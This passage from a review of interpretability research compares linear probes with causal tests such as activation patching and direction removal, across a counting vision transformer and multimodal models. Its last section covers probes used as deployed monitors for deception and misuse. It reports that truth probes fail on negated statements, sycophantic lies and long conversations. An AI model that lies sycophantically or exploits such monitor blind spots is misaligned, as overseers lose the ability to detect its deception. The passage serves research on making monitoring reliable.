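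Other measures can also show an effect of training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in the raw dimensions of a model's vectors, without an autoencoder. In untrained versions of three models, it found 0, 0 and 11 of them. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) measured how much features interfere with each other when read linearly. Features from autoencoders trained on a random copy of a model interfered almost as little as possible, as random directions do. Features from autoencoders trained on the real model interfered more in all ten layers compared. This shows that training changed how the features are arranged, but not that any of them has a meaning.

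### Counting squares and rectangles

With trees, the usual problem was that a probe found something the network doesn't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, also report the opposite, where the network uses something the probe doesn't find. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. The network has vectors for patches of the image and a summary vector, called CLS, from which it computes its answer. They trained linear probes to predict the count from single vectors, and used activation patching to test which vectors affect the answer.

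Suppose one image contains a square and a rectangle, and another contains only the square. In the middle layers, copying the square's vector from the first image into the second changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. The square is in both images, so its vector must also carry something about the rest of the image. Yet probes couldn't accurately predict the count from object vectors in these layers. In the last layers, the probes were over 90% accurate on object vectors, but patching those vectors no longer changed the answer.

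The summary vector showed a similar mismatch. Probes predicted the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the last layers.

Some of this follows from the network's design. After the last layer, nothing can move from the object vectors to the summary vector, so patching them there can't change the answer whatever they contain. The effect's disappearance a few layers earlier is more informative. In one test with four shapes, patching a single object vector raised the answer from 1 to 2 in layers 6 to 8 (numbered from 0) but had no effect in layers 9 to 11.

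The network may still use the count stored in the summary vector in the middle layers, despite the result of patching it there. Later layers still add information from the object vectors, and this could overwrite the patch, much as a second copy of a tree can hide the effect of an edit. Patching the summary and object vectors together would test this.

The most interesting claim is that the network uses something in the middle layers that probes barely detect. But the probes had to identify the exact count out of ten, while a patch only had to move the answer by one. Huang and Chang's additional images suggest that this difference matters. When they copied the rectangle's vector from an image with three shapes into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. The vector may have encoded something like "there are other shapes" instead of the total.

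A probe for that simpler property might have done well in the middle layers. If so, the information was decodable all along, and the original probe tested for the wrong property. This is still a good reason not to treat a low probing score as evidence that a vector doesn't matter. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern across 20 pairs of images, although all of them came from one network and one artificial task.

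### A direction that can be read but not cleanly removed

The third case comes from models that handle both images and text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, asked whether such models use what they learned from images when they reason about space in words. They took the direction from a model's average vector for images to its average vector for text, removed it while the model worked on text-only problems, and compared how much this hurt performance on spatial and logic problems.

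One of the models, BAGEL, has separate paths for understanding images and for generating them, which feed into the same language network. The direction from the generation path was selective, since halving it lowered scores on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on logic tasks. The direction from the understanding path was also decodable, with a probe accuracy of 73%, but halving it hurt spatial tasks no more than logic tasks. Zhang and colleagues present this as a case where a direction can be decoded but isn't the one the model causally uses.

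The design shows only that removing this direction doesn't selectively disrupt spatial reasoning. The model could still use the information along it for both spatial and other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues removed 16 directions from the understanding path instead of one, scores fell by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 on logic tasks, so those directions clearly affect the model's performance. Zhang and colleagues describe the path's spatial information as entangled with its general abilities, which fits the evidence better than saying the model doesn't use it. The result is therefore weaker than the one for the last layers of the counting network, where patching had no effect.

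### Detecting and explaining

Whether these gaps matter depends on the probe's purpose. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that probes have moved from analysis to deployment, where they monitor models for deception and misuse. If a probe used as a detector reliably flags wrong answers, it doesn't matter whether the network uses the direction the probe reads.

A probe should still work on kinds of cases that were absent from its training. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests this with a probe that detects when a language model has confused which entity in a text has which obligation. The researchers kept the trained probe fixed while they changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering information. In all six models and under all three changes, the probe detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.100 on average. The comparison matters because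 a probe isn't worth adding if it does no better than a signal the model already provides.

A truth probe that scores well on familiar statements can still fail badly on other kinds. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Selectivity wouldn't have revealed this, because it tests whether a probe has memorised words, not whether it works on a different kind of sentence.

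*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that truth probes worked across most subjects but failed on sycophantic lies, where a model says what the user wants to hear. Training on all the kinds of truth and lying together restored good performance, but testing whether the new probe generalises then requires a kind that was left out of training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that long contexts and conversations of several turns can also reduce probe performance. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes had an AUROC of only 63% when moved from one set of maths problems to another, even though the model stayed the same.

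A probe offered as an explanation needs different evidence. Zhang and colleagues' results for Chameleon-7B, another model of images and text, are a good example. They claim that this model uses its direction between images and text for spatial reasoning in words. Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a navigation task and raised it by 5.6 points on a logic task. The controls address several other explanations:

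- **General damage:** none of 101 random directions had a comparable selective effect.
- **The size of the change:** directions that removed as much of the vectors' length didn't selectively harm spatial tasks.
- **The choice of layer:** removing the direction at layer 20 had almost no effect.
- **Loss of other information:** putting the direction back at layer 6 recovered 8 points.

The last control does not explain most of the damage, but together the controls are much stronger evidence that the model uses the direction than a probe's accuracy could be. They would not be evidence that a detector based on the same direction works on new inputs.

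Another control gives only weak support for Zhang and colleagues' inference that training on images introduced the effect. They removed Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a similar design, and accuracy on the navigation task fell by only 2 points. But Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, so its directions have no particular meaning in LLaMA's vectors, and removing one should do about as little as removing a random direction. The Qwen models allow a fairer comparison because the version that handles images started from the text-only one. The direction already had a selective effect of 18.5 points in the text-only Qwen model, so training on images can't have created the effect from nothing.
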